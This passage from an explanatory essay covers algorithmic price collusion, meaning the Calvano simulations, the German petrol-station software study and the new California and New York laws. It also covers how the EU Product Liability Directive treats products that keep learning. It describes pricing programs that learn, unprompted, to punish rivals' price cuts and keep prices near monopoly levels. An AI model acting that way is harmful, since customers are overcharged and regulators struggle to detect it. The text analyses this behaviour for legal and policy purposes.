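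Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated markets for each of 10,000 combinations of learning settings. Average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A company that would earn $100 under competition and $150 under monopoly would therefore earn $135 to $145 on average.

When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the two then gradually returned to high prices. These temporary price wars made undercutting unprofitable. Without this response, the high prices could have meant that the programs had learned badly and were missing chances to undercut each other.

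Two further tests support this explanation. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future losses from a price war, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so couldn't respond to a price cut.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they took 850,000 rounds to settle, about 590 days at one price a minute, and a real market would change in that time. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulator first.

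### Why competition law struggles

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices. Two petrol stations that keep their prices high by watching each other's signs generally break neither law. Investigators therefore look for meetings and messages between competitors, and in Calvano's market there were none. The managers could truthfully say that they asked only for profit. The program code would support their account, because it contains a formula for updating estimates but no instruction to start a price war; that behaviour came from the 3,375 learned numbers.

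Investigators can test a pricing program for collusion in a way they can't test people. They can take a frozen copy of the program, enter a rival's price cut and record the response. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making it illegal to use pricing programs with certain collusive properties, which authorities could detect with such tests. They wouldn't need to find an agreement between companies, and each company would be responsible for its choice of program, which it can control. However, the authorities would have to distinguish a program that punishes price cuts from one that matches them as part of ordinary competition.

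### Petrol stations and state laws

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found in the 2020 version of their paper that adoption raised profit margins by 9% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In places with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption.

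Better demand forecasts don't easily explain this pattern, because they should also help a station that adopts the software alone or has no competitors. The delay is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. They couldn't examine the programs, so the study doesn't establish that any program learned to collude by trial.

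California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. New York's law targets software that collects data from several residential landlords and recommends rents or other terms to them.

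Both laws address a shared service that can coordinate its customers. The companies in Calvano's study had separate programs, no common supplier and no agreement, so they would probably fall outside both laws. Two companies that bought the same learning program might meet California's definition, but a prosecutor would have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

### Products that keep learning after sale

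European law closes more of the gap for physical injuries. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if they weren't at fault. It covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in May 2026.

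A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. Recital 32, in the explanatory preamble, adds that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour". This nearly reverses Matthias's conclusion, because selling an unpredictable product becomes a reason to hold its maker liable.

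Izquierdo Grau argues that Article 7(2)(c) should apply only to generative AI, which he describes as systems that keep learning from their surroundings. That definition is misleading because many systems that generate text stop learning after training, while a heating controller that generates nothing may keep learning for years. Article 7(2)(c) mentions only the ability to learn, so it seems better to apply it to any product with that ability.

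Lerch (2023) raises a different problem in *All Agents Created Equal?*, a study of an earlier draft of the directive. If engineers write a safety-related behaviour as explicit rules, a court can expect the program to follow them correctly. If they train a network instead, a court may tolerate some errors, because such methods only approximate the right answer. Companies could then be held to a lower standard because they left the behaviour unspecified. One way to prevent this is to count a product as defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the unpredictable behaviour, a test that Izquierdo Grau attributes to other legal scholars. A written limit on a learned policy could be such an alternative.

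### What an injured person must prove

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Proving a defect in a learned policy could be very difficult, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer does not disclose that evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

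If the case is still too difficult to prove because it is technically complex, the claimant only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027 that keeps learning to cut closer to the edges of gardens, and in 2029 it drives over a neighbour's foot. If the neighbour shows that this was an obvious malfunction, the court will presume that the mower was defective. It will also presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. The company normally couldn't avoid liability by proving that the mower was safe in 2027, because that defence doesn't apply to defects in software the manufacturer still controls,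 which includes software it can update.

The company has one other defence that resembles Matthias's argument. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. This test could be hard to meet. Players had apparently missed KataGo's weakness for years, but researchers found it by training an attacker, so a court might call a similar fault discoverable. Member states may keep existing laws that deny companies this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product.

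Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on sale, a limit Izquierdo Grau considers unsuitable for a product that keeps changing. The period restarts after a "substantial modification", and according to the preamble, continuous learning can cause one. But unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a change in performance or purpose counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. A manufacturer that foresaw what its product would learn might therefore stop being liable sooner than one that didn't.

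The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses for work. It doesn't cover overcharging, so customers of Calvano's companies couldn't use it to recover their money. It's also unclear whether the directive covers chatbots, so claims against their providers might fail. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* predicts that European courts will see cases like those in the United States, where people have sued chatbot providers over designs that allegedly contributed to addiction, depression and suicide.

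### Adoption by member states

All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, the law firm Faegre Drinker's survey, *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, found them at very different stages. Hungary had finished, having adopted its law on 16 December 2025. Baird (2026), writing with less than four months left, reported that important national differences were emerging. Wolf Theiss's *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, also describes uneven progress and predicts that countries will differ on procedure.

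Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an injured person generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. Until a country passes its own law, its courts can only interpret existing rules in line with the directive, and only as far as the wording of those rules allows. Even where the new law is ready, it covers only newly marketed products, so Wolf Theiss expects court decisions to take some time to clarify how the rules work in practice.
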